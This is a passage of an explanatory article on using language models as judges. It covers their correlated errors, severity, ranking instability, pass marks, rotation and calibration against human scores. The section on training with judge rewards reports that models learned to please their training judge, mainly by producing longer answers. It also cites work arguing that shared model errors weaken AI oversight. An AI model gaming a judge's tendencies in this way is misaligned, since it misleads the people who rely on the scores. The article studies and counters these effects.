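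The adjustment for difficulty is less conclusive. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. However, an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. Kohli's method counts errors on such items as unexplained dependence, although the judges may just find the same items difficult. The cause matters little to a developer, because the panel gets the item wrong either way.

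Kohli estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three inference datasets, roughly twice that of the language models. This comparison deserves more caution because no actual group of people produced the human figures. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the 100 available, as if people were interchangeable and labelled each item independently. This discards any habits a person carries from one item to the next. The effect should roughly cancel when averaged over all possible pairs of people, because pairs who think alike are more correlated than the estimate and other pairs are less so. But a real panel of like-minded people could have a much lower effective number.

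A larger problem is that the gold labels come from the same 100 people. If most of them misread an item, their misreading becomes the gold label, and language models that read the item correctly are marked wrong. The majority can never be marked wrong, so the comparison favours people. It shows that the models' errors cluster more than people's departures from the majority do, which is a weaker claim than saying that people's mistakes are more independent.

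### Can better vote-counting recover the loss?

Kohli tested whether three more sophisticated methods than a simple majority vote could close the gap between the actual panel and the independent one. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without gold labels. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to more accurate judges, and the third method also gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. The last two methods need gold labels, and Kohli estimated their weights on one part of the data and tested them on another.

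| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

According to the abstract, these methods close at most 11% of the gap, "even with access to the correct answers". The 11% comes from applying Dawid–Skene, which doesn't use the correct answers, to AlphaNLI. Accuracy weighting does use them, but it closed less than 1% of the gap. The figure also leaves out correlation-based weighting, which closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench. Kohli excludes this method as unstable because it lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

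The results don't fully support Kohli's conclusion that the problem is the correlated votes and that no weighting scheme can overcome it. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and by the study's own figures it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Accuracy weighting did so little because the judges were similar enough in accuracy to receive similar weights. Combining the votes differently recovers little, but gold labels can still be valuable for finding out which judge to trust.

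On MNLI, removing one judge also raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine possible cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had about average accuracy and made many of the same errors as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

### Shared errors across many more models

Nine models are a small sample, but much larger studies of language models as test-takers have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

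This measure differs from Kohli's, which records whether two judges are wrong on the same items, regardless of which wrong label they choose. The random baseline also favors Kim and colleagues' conclusion, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Part of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions.

Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of models from the same developer had more of their wrong answers in common, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for developer. With an average model, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 points more of its wrong answers on Helm, but only about 1 point more on Hugging Face.

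Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when judges graded free-text answers. It measured the similarity between two models with a coefficient of the same form as kappa, correcting for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Nine judges used their own knowledge to decide whether 39 models had answered exam-style questions correctly. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average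 correlation of 0.84.

Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models and good judges get the same questions right. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

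In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They call this a concern for AI oversight, the use of models to evaluate or train other models. As models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and rely more on other models to do so, but those models are increasingly likely to make the same mistakes.

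These studies and Kohli's used models that are now old, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results from September and October 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted. They took the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The LLM judge gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, whereas independent errors would have matched in 50.3%. For another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the LLM judges' developers also repeated the errors.

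Faulty human labels could account for some of these shared mistakes. If a label is wrong, good judges should all contradict it confidently. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes limit how much a second judge can improve agreement with the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing the verdicts on which Jev was unsure to one of the smaller LLM judges. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, this improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, because the LLM judge was usually wrong where Jev was wrong.

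### Does mixing model families help?

Choosing judges from different developers, the standard advice for making a panel more independent, made little difference in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, the two same-family pairs had error correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Even an unlimited panel in which every pair came from different families and had the average correlation of 0.389 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

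Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each family. Its effective number was 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. Kohli attributes this to selecting the best judges, which tend to fail on the same hard items. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more of their wrong answers.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of mixing models. It used seven models from different families, each with three prompts, to check whether the descriptions of 12,726 products supported statements about colour, material and other attributes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between set-ups that used the same model and at 0.34 between different models, which made the panel of 21 set-ups equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for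 the best single set-up. With only three votes, three different models averaged 91.8% and one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

This shows that adding a different model is better than rewording the prompt for the same one. Because every family had only one model, it doesn't show that the models should come from different families. Two models from the same developer might have done just as well.

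The panel's lead over the best judge is also less certain than it looks. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without review because the panel's majority matched the label assigned by the generating program. On those items, the panel counts as right by definition, and any judge that dissented counts as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. Applying the audit's error rates to the whole dataset would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. A judge that had correctly dissented would gain accuracy, so the panel's lead could shrink or disappear.

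Unanimous verdicts were more reliable in this study than in Kohli's. The expert checked 100 labels on which all 21 set-ups had agreed and found no mistakes, whereas 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts on MNLI in Kohli's study were wrong. It is usually much easier to tell whether a product description mentions a colour than whether one sentence follows from another. The two panels have similar effective numbers, so a developer can't judge from that number alone how far to trust a unanimous vote.

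*Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them, after an adjustment for how they used the scale. This figure measures disagreement between scores, not overlap between errors, so it doesn't establish the study's conclusion that mixing families makes errors more independent. As the random judges showed, scores can differ completely while errors correlate at 0.5. Judges from different families may make different mistakes, or they may weigh qualities differently while overlooking the same factual error. The study also found that mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result.

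There is another reason to mix families, even if the judges' errors aren't independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers by models from their own family. A panel drawn mostly from one developer would therefore give that developer's models an advantage, and a balanced panel would at least spread the favouritism among developers.

The studies suggest that mixing model families reduces shared errors slightly on average, but a developer's name is a poor guide to which judges will complement each other. Error correlations measured on a labelled sample are a better guide. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout correlated at only 0.161 on MNLI, which made the pair equivalent to 1.72 independent judges. The best set of five judges was equivalent to 2.17, and all nine were equivalent to 2.18.

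## What do scoring tendencies do to rankings and pass marks?

As in the kettle example, a judge that is equally severe on everything keeps the ranking the same but can change who passes. Suppose two chatbots deserve average scores of 7.5 and 6.5, and the pass mark is 6. A judge that takes 3 points off every score gives them 4.5 and 3.5, so the better chatbot still ranks first, but both fail.

The ranking can go wrong if different judges score the two chatbots. If the harsh judge scores only the better one and an accurate judge scores the other, the worse chatbot wins by 6.5 to 4.5. The ranking can also go wrong if a single judge scores both but favours one chatbot's style.

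The score model makes this precise. Let *Q* be a system's true average quality, and let *v* be how much judge *j* overrates a particular system, beyond the judge's general severity. If judge *j* scores systems A and B on the same items, the expected difference between their averages is

$$(\mu + Q_A + s_j + v_{Aj}) - (\mu + Q_B + s_j + v_{Bj}) = (Q_A - Q_B) + (v_{Aj} - v_{Bj})$$

Severity, *s*, drops out, but the system-by-judge interaction, *v*, remains. The larger *v* is compared with the real differences between the systems, the more their ranking depends on the choice of judge.

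### Rankings by different judges

The table shows the average scores that the five models in Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment gave themselves and one another. The highest score each judge gave is in bold.

| Model scored | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** | 8.75 |
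| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Three different models come first, depending on the judge. Qwen scores itself joint first, although the panel as a whole ranks it last. Differences in severity can't explain these changes in rank, because they would leave the gap between any two models the same under every judge, and the gap between Gemini and Qwen ranges from 0 to 2.72 points.

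The judges disagree less than their three different winners might suggest. The panel's top three models are within 0.14 points of each other, so a small interaction can reorder them. Every judge except Qwen puts Llama fourth and Qwen fifth. The five averages Qwen gives as a judge all lie within 0.15 points of each other, about the margin of error of each one, so its tie for first place mostly means that its scores barely distinguish the models.

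Severity matters when comparing scores from different judges. Llama gave the panel's weakest model 8.39, higher than the 8.20 GPT gave the panel's strongest.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the common practice of using one judge for everything. They repeatedly picked a judge at random and sampled from its scores. The winner differed from the panel's about half the time, whether the judge scored 5 answers per question or 50. This is roughly what we would expect from the table, since two of the five judges produce a different winner even with all the data, and Qwen's near-tie could produce either winner.

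Rankings were steadier on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health support sessions scored from 1 to 5, than on MT-Bench. Four of the five judges put the models in the same order, and a randomly chosen judge disagreed with the panel about the winner only 20% of the time. The judges still differed greatly in severity, and their average scores for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 3.31 to 4.49. One likely reason the rankings were steadier is that the panel's winner led by 0.50 points on MindEval but by only 0.03 on MT-Bench, which has a longer scale.

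Other studies have found similar instability among closely matched systems:

- Ayyagari compared rankings of ten models by four judges. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, Kendall's tau between judges was 0.87 to 0.96. On the harder Arena-Hard, it was 0.42 to 0.87, and Gemini and the Claude Sonnet judges disagreed about the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs. Some of the answers had been cut off, which may have affected the Arena-Hard result.
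- In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges reassessed 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems on which people had voted. Tau between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. With no ties, a tau of 0.17 means that the judge reversed about 41% of the pairs.
- *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants go usefully beyond what a user asks for. GPT-5.5 came first overall with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. On one sub-score, called Recovery, GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges. A narrower conclusion can therefore survive a change of judge even if the overall ranking doesn't.

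In the essay audit, Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity changes the ranking of the judges themselves. Developers often choose a judge by its agreement with human scores, and severity lowers some measures of agreement, including the form of kappa that the audit used. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa with and without the correction.

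Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places after the correction, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. This null result does not show whether scoring tendencies change the rankings of the systems or essays being judged. It is also weak evidence about rankings of judges, because the top five were within 0.031 of each other before the correction and the test could not detect reversals below the 0.107 threshold.

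### Why more questions can't settle a close ranking

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand measured how precisely a benchmark can separate systems. Nine judges scored answers by 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, for about 350,000 judgments in all. The systems were 14 models, each with three different prompt set-ups. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a new set that Anand selected for its ability to separate systems. (For the new set, the mix of systems was slightly different.)

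The error in a comparison between systems has four sources. Averaging over *I* items, *J* judges and *R* runs gives an error variance of

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system, item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system, judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system, item, judge}}}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{IJR}$$

A system's luck with particular items averages out, but a judge's overall preference for a system adds the same number *v* to every score the judge gives that system. Averaging over *I* items leaves *v* unchanged, so the variance of *v* is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items.

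Reliability here is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the other error terms vanish, leaving

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system, judge}}}$$

On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044, and the ceiling of 0.600 implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. With 30 items, the other sources of error added about 0.022, which gave a reliability of 0.46. Using 3,000 items would nearly eliminate that 0.022 but raise reliability only to 0.60.

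The ceiling depends on which judges a developer might have used. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge, run through a different provider. The table compares all nine with the six current models that Anand considers a more realistic selection. It also shows the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.80, the conventional threshold, with 30 items and three runs.

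| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With current judges, a single judge is therefore enough for three of the four sets to pass the threshold. Anand says that MT-Bench still can't pass, but its ceiling is only 0.002 below the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87, so the data are inconclusive. The formula implies a ceiling whichever judges are included.

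The ceiling also depends on how widely the systems differ, because systems that differ more are easier to rank. The 42 systems, each a combination of model and prompt, ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier. Ranking the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations lowers MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. One judge would put two neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges would barely reduce that rate.

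A high ceiling means that another judge would probably produce a similar ranking, but that ranking may still be wrong. On the SummEval news summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Are published improvements large enough to detect?

The same error variance gives the smallest difference between two systems that a comparison can reliably detect:

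$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' averages, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. With one judge and each benchmark's normal number of questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. Anand then collected 60 improvements that published papers had reported on scales convertible to 0–5. The median improvement was 0.28 points, below the smallest detectable difference on every benchmark.

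Most of those papers used their own benchmarks, whose precision nobody has measured, so the fairest comparison uses the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference MT-Bench can detect with 80 questions. An unlimited number of questions would lower that threshold only to just under 0.5.

The 17 improvements may still be real. The formula tests whether a difference would hold up with another judge from the panel, including the weak and outdated ones. It also treats the two systems as unrelated. Papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge may overrate both by a similar amount, in which case much of the interaction cancels. For such comparisons, 0.54 is probably too strict. But researchers who used only one judge can't check this, because they can't measure how much their result depends on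 that judge.

Error bars don't account for the choice of judge when researchers calculate them, as they typically do, by resampling the questions and keeping the same judge. Anand found that this method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, but the detectable differences with one judge and 30 questions were 0.58 to 1.24 points.

A leaderboard's final ratings can look more certain than the verdicts behind them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, which converts a judge's verdicts into weighted wins and losses and then into an Elo-style rating for each model. The judges' scores on five criteria left about 55% of the variance in their overall verdicts unexplained, but explained nearly all of the variance in the ratings. Some of this is ordinary averaging, since each rating combines hundreds of verdicts, but the ratings no longer show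 how inconsistently the judges applied the criteria.

### Changing the format

Anand's main experiment used one general rubric for all the questions. In a second experiment, the judges scored MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own instructions, ten-point scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3.

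The experiment changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so it doesn't show which change helped. Reference answers are a plausible cause, since judges also differ very little in severity when they grade exam answers against official solutions. Changing the format raised reliability more than adding many questions could have. With the benchmark's own format, a reliability of 0.75 takes two judges with 30 questions each or one judge with 77. A reliability of 0.78 takes three judges with 30 questions each or one judge with 209, and one judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

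Pairwise comparison raised the ceiling much further, to 0.986. Four judges compared systems' answers to 24 questions with those of GPT-4o mini, in both orders. One reason may be that a pairwise verdict records only which answer is better, so it is less affected by how each judge uses the scale. When judges give scores, Qwen's averages all fall within 0.15 points, and these smaller gaps between systems count as interaction even if the order is right.

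But the ceiling of 0.986 is high in large part because the systems differed so much. Their win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 points for the judge-specific part. Two systems whose win rates differ by 7 points, the median improvement in 53 published comparisons, are still hard to tell apart with one judge. The smallest detectable difference is about 10 points with Arena-Hard's 500 questions, and 70% of the published improvements are smaller than the difference detectable with a benchmark's usual number of questions.

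Only 11 systems had complete data, and Ayyagari's judges often disagreed about rankings on Arena-Hard even though they also made pairwise comparisons. So Anand's result is good evidence that pairwise comparison helps, but not that any single judge is enough to rank closely matched systems.

The format also introduces position bias. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That is more than the median published improvement, so a developer who always puts the new system first could mistake position bias for progress. The effect varied by system, reaching 25 points for one, so putting every system first wouldn't cancel it out. Showing each pair in both orders balances it.

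### Pass marks

A pass mark is a fixed score, so a severe judge can fail work that a more lenient one would pass. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for the Portuguese essays and used Nova Lite as the judge, whose scores averaged 148 points below the human reference. Of all the essays, 56% passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's, and only 1% did the reverse.

If Nova Lite took exactly 148 points off every essay, it would fail every essay that humans scored from 600 to 747, which is a large part of the passing range. The proportion of essays affected would differ in an ordinary class because of how Sunkavalli selected the essays.

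The English essays allow a firmer comparison because two people marked each one. On one set, Sunkavalli used the second person's mark as the standard, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 86% of all essays passed by this standard but failed by the judge's score, with a median of 66%. The equivalent figure for the first person's marks was 4%. The judges' average severity on this set ranged from about half a point to just over two points, enough to turn many passing marks into fails.

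The same problem arises when a school or developer tracks scores over time and the judge changes. For example, the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would look as if the students' writing had declined by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Yang and colleagues call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", because no one can tell from the scores alone whether the work or the judge has changed.

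### Training a model against different judges

A judge's habits can also change the model being judged if the scores are used as training rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each with a different judge but the same rubrics and training method. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, the judge gave each an overall score against a list of criteria, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

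The method compares each answer with the average of its group, so a judge's constant severity cancels out here too, and the model can learn only from the judge's preferences among the eight answers. The table shows the trained models' results on the English part of HealthBench, as percentages. Liu and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-4o mini, one of the training judges, and then regraded most of them with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training. They measured length separately, on 1,000 questions with a limit of about 4,000 characters.

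| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Answers that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 | not reported | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | not reported | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 43% |

The choice of training judge made a difference of 4.3 points, about as much as the gain from training with the least successful judge. The spread was slightly larger, 4.7 points, when GLM, the independent grader, scored the models. The model trained with GPT-4o mini scored about 3 points lower under GLM, while the one trained with DeepSeek scored less than 1 point lower. This suggests that training with GPT-4o mini partly taught the model to produce answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly.

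Answer length is the clearest sign that a judge's scoring tendency carries over to the model trained with it. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge scored well above the untrained model when the length limit was generous. Under a limit of about 4,000 characters, it scored 20.8, compared with 26.6 for the untrained model, because nearly all of the trained model's answers reached the limit.

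In logs from additional training runs, two judges gave the same answer very different scores. The rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the model wrote that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini gave this answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave it 1.96. A high score for such an answer teaches the model to violate the rubric if the other answers in the group score lower.

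The evidence is weaker for science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, models trained with different judges scored between 34.5% and 40.6%. When Liu and colleagues retested one model per judge with the answer choices in ten different orders, the scores ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%. The margins of error for HealthBench account only for the choice of questions, so some of the differences there could come from random variation between training runs.

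The choice of judge mattered less in a similar experiment. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Scores on hard prompts rose from 68.6 to between 70.4 and 71.9, and scores on a legal benchmark rose from 37.1 to between 41.3 and 42.8. The smallest judge produced the best result on both. Claude again rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it reached the length limit more often.

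The format may explain part of the contrast. *QUBRIC*'s judges checked each criterion separately, on questions the researchers had rewritten to have a definite answer. Liu and colleagues' judges gave one overall score. But the two experiments also used different models, judges and training data, and neither varied only the format.

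## Can scoring tendencies be corrected?

Some scoring tendencies can be corrected, and severity is the easiest. In the kettle example, adding 3 points to every score from the harsh judge makes its scores match the gold labels exactly. The judge that favours longer answers is harder to correct, because its average is already right and only its scores for particular answers are wrong. If every judge on a panel missed the same false claim in answer 4, no way of combining their scores would reveal it, and somebody would have to check the answer.

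### Averaging several judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of smaller models from different companies. The panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. On a set of factual questions, its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Much of that gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The panel also did only slightly better than its best member, Haiku, which reached 0.749 alone.

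Averaging judges' scores leaves the panel's average severity in the result, but it reduces judge-by-item interaction if the judges deviate in different directions. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the seriousness of coding agents' failures from 1 to 10. Averaging different models reduced error more than averaging repeated runs of one model. The average error was 0.90 points for the best single model, 0.85 for the best pair and 0.82 for the best trio. These gains are upper limits, since Apollo Research selected and tested the combinations on the same data, and a pipeline of language models supplied the reference ratings.

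Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the three language inference datasets from Kohli's study. They compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who chose it, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would match those human shares equally well. The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

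Nasser objects to averaging because if every judge has its own idea of quality, the average represents no judge's idea. In the kettle panel, for example, the average ranks the answers 2, 1, 3, 4, which matches no judge's ranking. The harsh judge and the noisy judge (averaged over its two runs) both rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, and the length-favouring judge ranks them 2, 4, 3, 1.

One reply is that the average doesn't have to be anyone's opinion. Zhu and colleagues treat the mean score of a fixed panel as the quantity they want to estimate. A developer can likewise define "quality" on a benchmark as the average score from five named models using a particular rubric. This definition is clear, and others can reproduce the score as long as the models remain available.

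However, the definition depends on which judges are on the panel. Without the length-favouring judge, the kettle answers average 7.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so answer 1 moves into first place. With a second copy of that judge, they average 5.25, 7.75, 5.25 and 4.75, and answer 2 leads. The reply shows that a panel mean can have a definite meaning, but the developer still has to justify the choice of judges.

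### Taking turns

Having five judges score every answer costs five times as much as using one. CyclicJudge, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, makes the judges take turns instead:

1. Choose a panel of judges and shuffle the benchmark's questions.
2. Have the tested model write one answer for every judge call in the budget. With five calls per question, it writes five answers to each question.
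3. Send the first answer to the first judge, the second to the second judge, and so on. After the last judge, start again with the first, and continue the cycle from one question to the next.
4. Average all the scores.

The judges in the kettle panel differ from the panel's average by −2, +1 and +1. If each scores two of six answers, these offsets add up to zero. But if the developer picks a judge at random for each answer, the harsh judge might score four of the six, which would lower the average score by one point. Shuffling the questions prevents one judge from getting most of the questions on one subject, such as mathematics.

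Zhu and colleagues compare this method with two others that use the same number of calls. One has all the judges score every answer, and the other picks a judge at random for each answer. For *n* questions, *B* calls per question and *K* judges, the variances of the benchmark score are

$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{nB}$$

$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{nB}$$

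$$V_{\text{cyclic}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{nB}$$

Here σ²_answer is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, σ²_judge is the variance between judges, and σ²_res is the residual variance. Using all the judges cancels their offsets, but the budget then covers only *B*/*K* answers per question. Random assignment and rotation both cover *B* answers, but random assignment leaves the offsets as extra noise, while rotation cancels them.

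For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the three variances were 0.266, 0.947 and 1.486. With 80 questions, five calls per question and five judges, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Variance of the benchmark score | Typical distance from the panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.951 | 0.98 |
| All judges on every answer | 0.0070 | 0.084 |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.0067 | 0.082 |
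| Rotation | 0.0044 | 0.066 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotation has 35% less variance than random assignment, but these figures treat the 80 questions as fixed. To estimate how Qwen would do on other questions of the same kind, we have to add 1.530/80, or about 0.019, to the variance in every row. This reduces rotation's advantage over random assignment to 9%.

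On MT-Bench, rotation also matched the full panel's winner more often than the other methods did. With five calls per question, the winner differed from the panel's in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five judges and 20% with rotation. With 50 calls, rotation's winner differed in only 0.2% of trials. On MindEval, the three methods that use several judges matched the panel's winner every time.

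Because each judge scores every system equally often, rotation also evens out a judge's preference for a particular system. But it corrects only averages. A single answer's score still depends on which judge scored it, so rotation doesn't help decide whether that answer passes.

Rotating judges cannot remove a bias they all share, because rotation only corrects scores toward the judges' mean, which includes that bias. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment Across Four LLM Evaluators* (2025), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored simulated counselling sessions. On two of the measures, all four scored higher than a panel of experts, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on one and 0.93 to 1.50 on the other. Rotating or averaging the four judges would leave scores about 1.5 points too high on the first measure and 1.15 on the second.

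### Calibrating judges to human scores

Removing a bias that model judges share requires an outside reference, usually an anchor set of items that people have scored. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores, too many for its expert panels. The researchers instead used the average score from three models, found that it was consistently stricter than the experts, and calibrated it on 300 expert scores.

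Sunkavalli tested the simplest kind of calibration on the Portuguese essays. It compares a judge's average with the human average on the anchor essays and adds the difference to the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli repeated this 200 times with different anchors, each time measuring the error on 400 other essays. These exploratory tests were not part of the preregistered plan. Across the twelve judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

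More anchors would hardly help. If the differences between a judge's scores and the human scores have a standard deviation of *s*, an offset estimated from *n* anchors leaves a typical error of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With *s* = 159.5, this formula gives 167, 162 and 160, exactly the figures from the audit. Even a few anchors are enough to estimate the judge's average fairly well. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and noise in both sets of scores, which no constant can remove.

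Calibration with 100 anchors reduced Nova Lite's wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised its wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because adding a constant to its scores also lifts some weak essays over the pass mark. In total, 26% of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

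### When severity varies with quality

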